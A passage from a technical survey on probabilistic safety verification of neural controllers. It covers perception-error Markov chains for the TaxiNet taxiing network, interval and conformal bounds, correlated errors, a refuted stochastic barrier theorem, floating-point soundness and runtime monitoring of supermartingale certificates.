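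With polynomials of high degree, these bounds can come close to the true value. One example is a random walk that starts at −0.9, takes uniform steps between −1 and 1, and must not rise above 0. Its probability of surviving ten steps is at most 0.514, and simulation gives 0.479. For a two-dimensional population model over 50 steps, the new condition gives an upper bound of 0.820, the older bounded condition gives 0.945, and a million simulated runs give an estimate of 0.814. Neither example has Gaussian noise or a neural controller, and failure is common in both.

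## Replacing a perception network with a probabilistic error model

The controller in the running example reads the state directly. Many neural controllers instead rely on a perception network that estimates the state from camera images. Bound propagation needs a formula for every step between the state and the control input, but there is usually no formula for computing the tens of thousands of pixels in an image from an aircraft's position on a taxiway. The same position also produces different images in different light and weather.

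In simple scenes, a formula can give the camera image from the state. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) builds images of carts and jointed arms from parts that move with the state, and propagates bounds through those images. For scenes without such a formula, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to draw the image from the state, then verifies the loop with this network in place of the camera. The resulting reachable sets are sound for that loop, but nobody has proved that the real camera behaves like the network.

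A third approach replaces the camera and the perception network with a table that gives, for each true state, the probability of each possible estimate.

### From labelled images to a Markov chain

Divide the states into cells, and let α(s, e) be the probability that the network reports cell e when the true cell is s. To estimate α, run the network on images whose true states are known and count the results. The table of counts is a confusion matrix, and dividing each row by its total gives α. If the controller g turns the estimate e into an input and the plant f then determines the next cell, the probability of moving from s to s′ is

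P(s, s′) = Σ α(s, e), summed over all estimates e with f(s, g(e)) = s′.

This is a finite Markov chain, so a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM can compute the probability that it reaches an error state within a given number of steps. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) goes from classification errors to model checking in this way. The size of the chain does not depend on the number of neurons in the network.

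For the running example (figures are again original calculations), suppose the perception network outputs the true state with probability 0.95 and otherwise misses the deviation and outputs 0. After a miss, the controller does nothing and the plant multiplies the state by 1.2. The transition kernel becomes a mixture of two Gaussians, one centred at g(x) with weight 0.95 and the other at 1.2x with weight 0.05. If misses are independent, the sum of the per-step limits over ten steps rises from 0.00015 to 0.0022.

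### The aircraft taxiing study

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. The study divides distances of up to 8 metres on either side into five cells and headings of up to 35 degrees into three. Leaving either range counts as an error. The confusion matrices come from 11,108 images. The matrix for heading is as follows.

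| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Overall, the network picks the right cell for 70 per cent of headings and 62 per cent of distances.

The study also tests a run-time guard, which uses a set of rules to reject an image when certain neurons take values that tend to accompany large errors. The system then takes another image, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. About 82 per cent of the images pass, and on these the accuracy rises to 76 per cent for heading and 66 per cent for distance.

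Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the resulting failure probabilities and print the model's code. The approximate values below were calculated by hand from that code for this report. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight.

| Moves | Guard | Leaves the taxiway | Turns too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 3 | yes | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 29 | no | 21% | 26% |
| 29 | yes | 14% | 13% |

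The guard clearly helps, but the high probabilities are less informative about the real aircraft because the model is coarse. A single turn changes the heading by a whole cell, and a single move can shift the aircraft sideways by a whole cell of 3.2 metres. The model also treats errors in distance and heading as independent.

Entries in a confusion matrix are estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues use the FACT tool to turn the counts into a confidence interval for the final failure probability. FACT could not analyse more than three moves within two hours, even after they had removed every transition that never occurred in the data. Removing these transitions is unsafe in principle. The network classified none of the 2,101 images with a left heading as "right", but by the 3/n rule the true probability could still be 0.14 per cent. This mistake can be serious because an aircraft heading left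 may turn further left and out of range if the network estimates that it is heading right. In a shorter test, keeping the unseen transitions hardly changed the interval but raised the running time from 6 to 141 seconds.

### Intervals for the error probabilities

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) build the uncertainty into the chain. Their example is a car that brakes when a detector detects an obstacle ahead. For each cell, they compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a conservative confidence interval for a proportion. For example, if a detector misses the obstacle in 10 of 200 images, the 95 per cent interval for its miss probability is 2.4 to 9.0 per cent. If the interval for each of n cells holds with confidence 1 − δ/n, then by the union bound all n intervals hold together with confidence at least 1 − δ.

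Such an interval describes only the average over a cell. In one test, the detection probability at distance d metres is 1/(1 + exp(0.1(d − 35))), which falls from 0.62 at 30 metres to 0.38 at 40. With enough data from a cell spanning this range, the interval shrinks to a narrow band that excludes both values. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a logistic curve to all the data and widen each interval, on both sides, by the amount the curve varies across the cell. Smaller cells need less widening but contain fewer images.

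In this test, the widened intervals always contained the simulated probability of safety, while the original intervals contained it only for very small cells. The proof assumes that the fitted curve varies across each cell at least as much as the true detection probability does. This assumption is mild in the synthetic test, where the true probability is itself a logistic curve, but it is unproved for a real detector. A second case study uses the detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA.

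In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) also build an interval Markov decision process from Clopper–Pearson intervals. In their first case study, an agent steers towards a waypoint whose position it estimates with noise. They collect 200 estimates in each of 576 cells. In the second, they collect 100 camera images of the Mountain Car in each of 1,008 cells.

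The proved probability that the agent reaches its waypoint lies between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where it starts. Model checking gave a success probability between 0.58 and 1, while every simulated run under the original conditions succeeded. For the Mountain Car, the bound is 0.9991 from two states already close to the goal.

The printed algorithm has two gaps. It divides the permitted error among the possible estimates within a cell but not among the cells, so the stated 95 per cent confidence holds only for each cell separately. It also assigns no interval to estimates that never occurred in the data.

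### Separate models for different conditions

A confusion matrix that combines data from good and bad conditions may not accurately describe the network's errors in either. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the TaxiNet images by lighting. The network's heading accuracy is 91 per cent on bright images and 54 per cent on dark ones. They build one Markov chain for each condition and combine the chains into sequences of 20-step stretches.

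A matrix A and a vector b summarise each stretch. A contains the probabilities of moving between cells without an error, and b contains the probability of an error from each starting cell. Two stretches in a row have the summary

A = A₁A₂, b = b₁ + A₁b₂,

so a new sequence requires only matrix multiplication. The table gives the worst-case error probability over two stretches when the aircraft starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9.

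| Lighting | Error probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled data | 0.307 |

The pooled model overstates the risk tenfold in bright light and understates it in the dark. Its figure of 0.307 is also lower than the 47 per cent total calculated above, even though that total covers fewer steps. One difference is that Watson and colleagues count errors in distance and heading jointly.

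If the order of the conditions is unknown, they look for a set of starting distributions from which each kind of stretch causes an error with probability at most ε. After a stretch without an error, the aircraft's distribution must again lie in the set. The error probability over k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, whatever their order. For bright light alone, ε can be 0.01, which gives a bound of 0.096 for ten stretches. For any mixture of bright and dark, they find ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 0.67 for three stretches.

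For a simulated racing car, the same method gives a worst-case error probability of 0.338 for four left turns and 0.069 for four right turns. Watson and colleagues advise caution about the absolute numbers because the models are so coarse. The probabilities are also point estimates, without the intervals that the previous methods give.

To test whether an existing model still holds under new conditions, Peper and colleagues use new data to compute, for each cell, a Bayesian distribution over the true estimate probabilities, then measure how much of that distribution lies inside the model's intervals. The overall score is the median over all cells. Four data sets from the original conditions scored between 0.65 and 0.78. Ten data sets with a large added bias scored 0.0000, and with that bias the system's success rate had fallen to between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent.

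The test therefore detects large changes. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller ones, which they could not clearly label as inside or outside the model, so it is unknown whether the test can give an early warning. The median is also too weak a criterion for a proof, because nearly half the cells could lie outside their intervals without affecting it, whereas the safety bound requires every cell to be inside.

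### When errors persist from one image to the next

All these chains draw a fresh perception error at every step. Real errors often persist, because the glare or fog that spoils one image is usually still there in the next. Suppose a crash takes three consecutive misses, each with probability 0.05. If the misses are independent, the crash probability is 0.05³ = 0.000125. If they always occur together, it is 0.05, 400 times higher, even though the confusion matrix is the same.

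The running example shows the same effect. With independent misses, the failure probability over ten steps is at most 0.0022. If the camera instead has a 0.05 probability of failing for the whole run, the overall failure probability is at least 0.029, because a failed camera leaves the loop without control and the state is then outside the safe set at step 10 with probability 0.59.

The taxiing model's guard relies heavily on images failing the check independently. If they do, the chance that ten in a row fail is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But dirt on the lens could make all ten fail.

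Intervals help only a little with correlated misses. The model checker may pick a different probability from the interval at each step, so the bound remains sound if the chance of a miss, given the history so far, always stays within the interval. With an upper limit of 9 per cent, three misses in a row have a probability of at most about 0.0007. But if misses always occur together, the chance of a second miss after the first is 1, far outside the interval. Collecting more data makes this worse, because the interval narrows and allows for less correlation.

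A more direct remedy is to add the recent past to the state. If a miss follows another miss with probability r, three misses in a row have probability 0.05r², or 0.0125 for r = 0.5. The chain then has to record whether the last image was a miss, and r has to be estimated from video, since unrelated images contain no information about it. The amount of data needed grows quickly. TaxiNet's 15 cells and 15 possible previous estimates make 225 combinations, so 11,108 images would average about 49 per combination.

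Conditioning the error model on the environment works if the environment explains why errors occur together. Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of obstacles in clear weather and 41 per cent in fog, and one run in ten is foggy. The average miss rate is 5 per cent. The probability of three misses in a row is one in a million in clear weather, 0.069 in fog and 0.0069 overall, which is about 55 times the probability calculated from the average rate if errors were independent. Separate models for clear weather and fog capture this difference, but they still assume that errors are independent within each condition.

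### Bounds on the error over a whole run

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) avoids the independence assumption by applying conformal prediction with each whole run as one data point. The score of each of N recorded runs is its largest perception error. With the scores in increasing order, η is the one at position (N + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. If a new run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its largest error is at most η with probability at least 1 − δ, however the errors within a run depend on each other. Applying conformal prediction to each step separately would need a union bound over the steps, which usually gives much wider limits.

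Perception errors are often large only in certain states, such as at high speed. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the state space into regions, each with its own error limit η and its own share of δ. An earlier version, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), gave every region the same share. The newer version uses a search algorithm to choose both the regions and the shares. Worst-case reachability under these limits gives sets that contain the whole true run with probability at least 1 − δ. In tests on a Mountain Car with a camera and a small racing car with a laser scanner, the sets were much smaller than with limits that vary only with time.

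Bounding the probability of rare failures requires a lot of data. The position (N + 1)(1 − δ) is at most N only if N is at least 1/δ − 1, so 19 runs are enough for δ = 0.05, but δ = 10⁻⁶ needs 999,999. Splitting δ among regions raises these numbers.

Worst-case analysis also weakens the guarantee when the plant has its own noise. In the running example, an estimation error of at most 0.1 changes the control input by at most 0.09. The loop tolerates a total disturbance of ±0.25, which leaves ±0.16 for the Gaussian noise. The truncation bound for ten steps then rises from 0.117 to 0.69, and δ must be added to that.

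A set-valued perception model gives a range of possible estimates for each state, with no probabilities. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) design such ranges for a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives between rows of crops. They fit the centre of each range to data, then make the range as large as possible while keeping the control loop provably safe. The proof holds for any sequence of estimates within the ranges, even if their errors are correlated.

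The proof does not show that the real network's outputs stay within the ranges. Hsieh and colleagues measure this separately, and in favourable conditions more than 90 per cent of the outputs are within them. That rate is much too low for a long run. If each output had an independent 90 per cent chance of being in range, the probability that all the outputs in a 100-step run are in range would be only 0.00003. A conformal score computed over whole runs could estimate this probability without assuming independence.

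## What the guarantees assume and how they can fail

Most of the methods in the preceding sections give a sound bound. ProbStars give a value that is exact except for error in the polytope integrals. Methods that learn from recorded data give a bound that holds with a stated confidence, because the data may be unrepresentative. The table lists the information about the noise that each method requires.

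| Method | Kind of claim | What must be true of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation with a union bound | Sound | Its tail mass is known |
| Barrier 4x² in the running example | Sound | Given the past, its mean is 0 and its variance at most 0.01 |
| Set erosion | Sound | Given the past, it is sub-Gaussian with a known σ |
| Exponential barrier | Sound | Its distribution is known, and large values are rare enough |
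| Gaussian mixtures, interval Markov chains | Sound | Its distribution is known, and steps are independent |
| ProbStars | Exact apart from integration | It is Gaussian, with known parameters |
| Recorded disturbances or runs | Holds with stated confidence | The records are independent and come from the conditions of use |

Mixtures with a Wasserstein ball relax the assumption in the fifth row by allowing a set of distributions. Nearly all the methods also require a correct plant model, and all require correct arithmetic.

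### A noise level of 0.12 instead of 0.1

If the disturbance in the running example actually has a standard deviation of 0.12, the comparison with a linear loop puts the long-run failure probability per step between 154 and 308 in a million, up from between 7.45 and 14.9 in a million. The true probability that a path fails within 100 steps is then between about 0.014 and 0.030. The figures for this loop are again original calculations.

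| Method | 100-step bound proved for 0.1 | Bound recomputed for 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a linear loop | 0.0015 | 0.030 |
| Set erosion | 0.017 | 0.29 |
| Exponential barrier | 0.033 | no information |
| Truncation at ±0.25 | 0.71 | 0.98 |

The tightest bound is now too low by a factor of at least nine, and the interval chain's 0.0057 is also too low. Set erosion's 0.017 could be above or below the true probability. The other two old bounds still exceed the true probability, but only because they were loose to begin with. The proof behind the exponential barrier no longer works, because from the edge of the safe set, where the barrier equals 1, its expected next value is now about 1,460. A flatter exponential, with 22.5 in place of 30, gives a bound of 0.28.

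Tail probabilities are this sensitive because the safe set ends 4.3 long-run standard deviations from zero. At that distance, a 1 per cent error in the noise level changes the failure probability by about 20 per cent. Estimating a standard deviation with a standard error of 1 per cent takes about 5,000 recorded disturbances.

Errors in the other assumptions have similar effects. If the plant multiplies the state by 1.3 instead of 1.2, the long-run failure probability is at least 32 in a million per step, more than twice the old limit. If a steady wind replaces the independent disturbances, so that one Gaussian value acts throughout the run, the loop fails within ten steps with probability 0.0064, about 43 times the bound of 0.00015 that assumes independence. The truncation bound still holds in its union form. Perception errors that persist from image to image also violate the independence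 assumption.

### A theorem that promised certain safety

A guarantee can also fail because its proof is wrong. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) considers a continuous-time system whose controller chooses its input to keep a function h positive. The safe set contains the states where h is at least zero. The function h is a zero-control barrier function only if, at every state x where h is positive, the controller can keep the average rate of change of h at or above −h(x).

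Without noise, this condition keeps the system safe, because h cannot shrink faster than e^(−t) and so never reaches zero. Clark stated that the same condition keeps a system with Gaussian noise safe forever with probability one. Simulations of several agents avoiding one another seemed to support the theorem.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes Clark's earlier theorem with a simple example. Let the state be pure Brownian motion with no control, let the safe set be x ≥ 0, and take h(x) = x. The average rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −h(x) throughout the safe set, so the theorem's condition holds. But Brownian motion eventually becomes negative. Starting from 1, it does so within one unit of time with probability 0.32 and within 100 units with probability 0.92. The condition limits only the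 average of h, and individual paths can go far below the average.

The faulty proof splits time at the moments when h crosses a chosen level θ. While h is below θ, the proof compares it with a simpler process that has the same noise and a steady downward drift. It then moves from one interval to the next by induction. This covers all of time only if the crossing times go to infinity. But a Brownian path that reaches θ crosses it infinitely often within any length of time afterward, however short. All the later crossing times therefore coincide with the first, the intervals between them have length zero, and the induction never gets past the first crossing.

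Clark used the same argument for reciprocal barrier functions, which tend to infinity at the edge of the safe set. In that case So and colleagues found no counterexample, and they proved the theorem by another route. Applying the result to 1/h gives a repaired condition for h. Write μ for the average rate of change of h and s for the strength of its noise. The controller must then ensure

μ − s²/h ≥ −h²α(h),

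where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The new term s²/h grows without limit near the edge, so the controller has to push back harder and harder as h approaches zero.

Whether h can reach zero depends on how fast the push grows as h shrinks. If μ/s² equals γ/hᵖ, then h can reach zero when p is below 1 and the noise does not fade. It never does when p is above 1, or when p = 1 and γ is at least 1/2. A push proportional to 1/√h is therefore not enough, even though it is unbounded. The printed lemma adds that h stays a positive distance away from zero, but its proof contradicts this for p above 1. Real actuators have limits, so they can't supply the required push near the edge unless the noise fades there.

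So and colleagues list five later papers that relied on the false guarantee. A sixth paper used the same functions but claimed safety only for a finite time, and the error does not affect it. The error also does not affect the finite-horizon barrier bounds in this field, which rest on Ville's inequality and not on the refuted theorem.

### Rounding errors

Proofs about neural networks usually treat the weights and states as real numbers, but computers round after every operation, so the result can depend on the precision and the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. A verifier may handle its own rounding correctly and still prove something only about the real-number network, rather than the network as a computer runs it.

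Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the numerical precision or order of operations and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested missed the hidden behaviour. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, since the deployed network still rounds.

The effect is much smaller for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for pairs of nearby images that a network classifies differently even though a formally verified certifier had ruled this out. Such pairs exist at the following distances.

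| Precision | Distance between the two images |
|---|---|
| Half (16 bits) | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| Single (32 bits) | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Double (64 bits) | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The search found no false certificates for the ordinary networks at the distances that matter in practice, 0.14 to 0.3. Murray then added a constant of a million to every neuron in one layer of a digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the next. In real arithmetic the change almost cancels, and the network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. But the rounding errors grew about a millionfold, and 24 of 9,549 certificates became false. For a similarly altered network on a harder image set, 7.9 per cent of certificates became false. To correct for this, Murray computes a separate limit on how far rounding can move the outputs and requires that much extra margin.

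Both papers deal with classifiers, but the same remedy works for a control loop, where rounding acts as a small extra disturbance with a known limit. In the running example, half precision changes the control input by less than 0.0005. The loop halves old errors at every step, so the state moves by at most 0.001, which raises the long-run limit on the failure probability by about 4 per cent. In single precision the increase is less than one part in 100,000. Rounding matters far less than a 20 per cent error in the noise level.

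Rounding error can also make a probability bound unsound. When t is large, computing a Gaussian tail as 1 − Φ(t) subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In single precision, the result can be off by 0.4 per cent at 4.33 standard deviations and is exactly zero at 5.5. In double precision, it becomes zero at about 8.3. The true probability is positive, so zero is not a valid upper bound. Computing Φ(−t) directly avoids the problem.

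Optimisation solvers also satisfy their constraints only approximately. If a barrier violates its growth condition by at most η, adding η to the permitted growth c restores the condition but raises the failure bound over T steps by ηT. With η = 10⁻⁶ and 1,000 steps, the increase is 0.001, which is small compared with a failure bound of 1 per cent but a thousand times larger than a bound of one in a million.

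### Guarantees from recorded disturbances

When the noise distribution is unknown, recorded disturbances can be used instead. The guarantee is then that, with confidence 1 − δ, the failure probability is at most ε. The confidence refers to the collection of the data. If many engineers each recorded their own disturbances and followed the same procedure, on average at most a fraction δ of them would obtain a false bound. Averaged over both the data and the run, the failure probability is therefore at most ε + δ, so a bound of one in a million with 99.9 per cent confidence supports an overall figure of only about one in a thousand. Raising the confidence usually requires few extra samples, however, because the number needed tends to grow only with log(1/δ).

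It also matters whether the confidence covers all states together or each state separately. The finite-time method of Wu and colleagues has versions of both kinds. The version for all states, which gives the bound (1 − ε)ᵀ on safety, requires a barrier that is linear in its coefficients. A more general version needs

M ≥ (5/ε)(log(4/δ) + N log(40/ε))

samples, where N measures the complexity of the family of barriers. For 15 coefficients, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this comes to about 66,000 samples, against about 4,400 for the linear version. It also guarantees less, namely one step from any single state chosen in advance. A misleading data set may be misleading at different states for different engineers, so every data set could be wrong somewhere. The run might then go exactly there, which is why one-step guarantees of this kind can't simply be chained together.

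Wu and colleagues raise a related doubt about several earlier papers on data-driven barriers, writing that the papers' use of Chebyshev's inequality needs further justification. The inequality holds for a function fixed beforehand, but the papers apply it to a barrier chosen after looking at the data.

In the first experiment, with bounded noise, the probabilistic method proves a safety probability of 0.951 over five steps with 99.9 per cent confidence. Its guarantee covers 65 per cent of the safe set, compared with 45 per cent for a worst-case method given the noise bounds. On a predator-prey model, it proves a safety probability of 0.857 over three steps, while the worst-case method finds nothing. On a jet-engine model with strong uniform noise, the probabilistic method finds no usable set even for ε = 0.99.

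The version based on expected values works on the jet engine, and its one-step bound is about 0.01 weaker than it would be if the distribution were known. But it needs far more data. With the first experiment's settings, the printed formula requires at least 21 million samples (if the polynomial has a constant term), which is feasible only because a computer generates them.

*Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions* takes a different approach and modifies the controller while it runs. The piecewise-affine method describes the safe set by linear inequalities and changes each proposed input as little as possible, so that the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − δ′. A failure probability of at most ε over T steps then requires

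δ′ ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/T).

The method needs only a quantile of the noise in the direction of each inequality, which is a value that the noise falls below with a given small probability. It estimates this quantile from the sorted data. If the noise doesn't depend on the state, one estimate is enough for the whole run, and the confidence doesn't decline as the horizon grows.

The main test is a simulated four-legged robot in a corridor one metre wide, with a base controller designed to steer towards a wall. With known Gaussian noise and a permitted failure probability of 0.1 over 20 steps, 3.7 per cent of runs failed. An earlier method based on supermartingales was much more conservative, and only 0.02 per cent of its runs failed. With an unknown noise distribution and 108,430 samples, 3.8 per cent of runs failed, and each step took 1.3 milliseconds on average. A competing method based on conformal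 prediction took about half an hour per step. The sample was that large to accommodate the competing methods, since the tested method's own formula requires fewer than 900. But the stated confidence in this test is only 80 per cent.

For a fixed controller, the basic form of this condition assumes that the system is in the worst safe state at every step. In the running example, that state is 0.5, from which the loop leaves the safe set with probability 0.0062. The resulting bound is 0.060 for ten steps and 0.46 for 100. Truncating the noise at −0.35 and 0.25 gives slightly higher bounds of 0.063 and 0.48.

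Without an assumption about the tail of the disturbance distribution, data provide no information about disturbances larger than the largest one recorded. This method therefore needs at least about 3T/ε samples to limit the total risk over T steps to ε with 95 per cent confidence. For a 1 per cent risk over 100 steps, that is about 30,000 samples.

### Sampling whole runs

Engineers can also skip the noise model and simulate whole runs, as Cleaveland and colleagues did for the racing car mentioned in the first section. They record how close the car comes to a wall in each run and bound the value-at-risk, the level that a loss stays below with probability β. The loss here is the shortfall from the required distance, so a negative value at β = 0.9 means that at least 90 per cent of runs keep their distance. From N runs, the bound is the recorded loss at the level β + c, where

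c = √(log(π²N²/(3δ))/(2N)).

With the 50,000 runs used for each controller and δ = 0.05, c is 0.016. The method then gives no result for β above 0.984, however well the car drives, so it can't show that fewer than 1.6 per cent of runs fail. If all 50,000 runs were safe, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below 0.006 per cent. The formula is better suited to comparing controllers than to bounding the rate of rare failures.

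The results depended heavily on the sensor model. All six controllers had negative values with an idealised laser scanner, but positive values both when five of the 21 laser readings failed and when the scanner model was learned from real recordings. The best controller with the idealised scanner was the worst with the learned one, and the fifth-best became the best. For the underwater vehicle, the ranking carried over from a simple model to a detailed simulator.

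Cleaveland and colleagues also prove that the risk in the real system exceeds the risk in the model by at most the risk of the distance between their trajectories. For the car with the learned scanner, this gives upper bounds on the value-at-risk of 0.8 to 2.0, depending on the controller, while the measured values are 0.05 to 0.12. The proof requires the risk of a sum to be at most the sum of the risks. Conditional value-at-risk (the average loss in the worst cases) has this property, but value-at-risk doesn't in general, so the car's bounds are unproven.

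### Checking a certificate during operation

Since no proof can establish its own assumptions, the remaining option is to test them on the running system. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, do this with a betting game. A monitor starts with one unit of money and bets at every step that the certificate's value will rise by more than the proof allows. The score W is the excess over the permitted change, scaled so that it is never below −1. With a stake λ between 0 and 1, chosen before the next state is known,

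new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λW).

If the certificate's condition holds, W is at most zero on average, so the wealth is a non-negative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches this threshold. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is 20, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, however long the system runs. The monitor doesn't require the noise distribution, but it requires a limit on how far the certificate can fall in one step.

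The stakes determine how soon it detects a real violation. Giacobbe and colleagues compare stakes based on all past scores equally, on recent scores, and on scores from nearby states. In 18 tests on altered control systems, the nearby-states strategy raised an alarm in 84 per cent of runs, and the other two in 28 to 30 per cent. On 16 pairs of neural controllers and certificates from Badings and colleagues' work on logarithmic certificates, the nearby-states strategy raised an alarm in 43 per cent of runs, and the other two in 11 per cent.

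A monitor that pools all states can miss a violation that occurs in only some of them, as the running example shows. The barrier 4x² with c = 0.04 is valid for a disturbance standard deviation of 0.1. At 0.12, its condition fails, but only for states between −0.070 and 0.077. Over a long run, the barrier's average change is still close to zero, well below the permitted 0.04, because the state keeps returning to the same region.

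Small violations take a long time to detect. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened the feedback in a linear system by 5 per cent, the condition failed at every step, yet each monitor detected this in fewer than half of the runs. When they weakened it by 20 per cent, every monitor detected the violation in every run, after a median of 1,300 to 2,300 observations. In a water-tank test, the best monitor missed the milder fault in all 50 runs and detected the stronger one in 34, after a median of 28,507 observations. By their formula, a violation with an average score of 0.05 could take 19,000 steps to detect with 95 per cent probability, and an accident may well happen before then.

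If the plant model is reliable, checking the noise directly is faster. In the running example, subtracting the predicted state from the observed one gives the disturbance, and about 100 steps are enough to tell a standard deviation of 0.12 from 0.1. This check would miss a rare large gust, and the monitor would not detect one until it occurred.
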